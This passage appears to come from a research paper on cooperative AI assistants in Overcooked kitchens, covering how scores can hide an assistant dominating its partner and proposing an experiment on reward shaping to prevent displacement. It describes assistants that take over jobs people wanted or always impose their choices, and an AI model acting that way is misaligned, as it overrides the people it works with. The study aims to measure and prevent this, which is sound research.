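Even tests with real people can fail to reveal dominance if the players are told to aim for a high score because, as Yu and colleagues point out, they may adapt to whatever the assistant does. The researchers therefore let their 60 volunteers play freely first and rank the assistants by how much they helped, and only then asked for the highest score. People clearly preferred HSP in free play. When they played for score, the assistants all did about equally well with them in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, so scores alone would not have revealed a difference there.

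### Kitchens that one cook can run alone

In a kitchen where one cook can do everything, the assistant can get a good score without helping anyone. A simple control is to pair it with a partner that never moves. If the team scores no higher with a person than with the motionless partner, the person's actions added nothing to the score.

A kitchen that needs both cooks solves this problem, but researchers can't use it to test whether an assistant would take over the whole job if it could. This limit applies to Forced Coordination and to NestRL's kitchen, where every dish needs an ingredient from each side of the room. An assistant in NestRL's kitchen can dominate its partner by always choosing the recipe, but it can't leave them with nothing to do.

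The best test is a kitchen between these extremes, where one cook can manage alone but two who cooperate do measurably better. In the passing example with v = 12, cooperating scores 1.8 points, or 20 per cent, more than working alone. If cooperation adds only 1 per cent, a helpful assistant will score barely higher than one that ignores its partner. Researchers should therefore publish three scores for every layout: one cook working alone, a good pair that passes nothing, and a good pair that cooperates fully.

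### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained an assistant with exact potential-based shaping and then measured displacement with people. Overcooked researchers usually train with event bonuses, as Ahmad and colleagues do. *MARS-RA* used a potential in Overcooked but had no human partners.

The experiment would need three versions of one kitchen, differing only in how far the human must carry a passed ingredient. In the first, passing should earn clearly more than working alone. In the second, the two should earn about the same, and in the third, working alone should earn more. The designers would solve a simplified copy of each kitchen to confirm this for the human model, then run a pilot to check that it also holds for people.

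They would train five assistants for each kitchen, with the same human model and the same number of steps:

- one with the team reward only;
- one with a potential that rises when the human has something useful to do;
- one with that potential reversed;
- one with a plain bonus based on the same signal;
- one with a permanent reward for the human's share of the work.

Each assistant needs several training runs, because a single run could reach a helpful equilibrium by luck. In the third kitchen, the designers should also train a second set of assistants for ten times as long, in case the potential keeps the human involved only while the assistant is still learning.

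Every participant would first play alone and say which jobs they want. They would then play with the assistants in random order, without knowing which was which. This part would start with free play, before anyone mentions a high score. The study would need about 34 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two assistants, which is roughly the size of the differences in the NestRL study.

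The researchers would measure displacement mainly by the share of each person's chosen jobs that the assistant took over, keeping idle players in the data. They would test dominance by asking people to switch pots or routes between rounds. They would also record the team score, the hand-overs in each direction, people's ratings, and which assistant people chose for a final round.

The case for steering by potentials would be weaker if, in the first two kitchens, the assistant with the good potential displaced people as often as the one with no shaping. It would also be weaker if the reversed potential did as well as the good one, because the potential would then have had no influence on which equilibrium the pair reached.

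The third kitchen is the clearest test of the claim that the reward itself must change. Displacement should return there with longer training under the good potential but not under the permanent reward. If people still had a real share of the work after ten times the training with the good potential, the theorem's limit would matter little in practice. The claim would also be weaker if people who wanted to cook were no more likely to choose the assistant with the permanent reward, because the team would then have given up soup for something its members didn't value.
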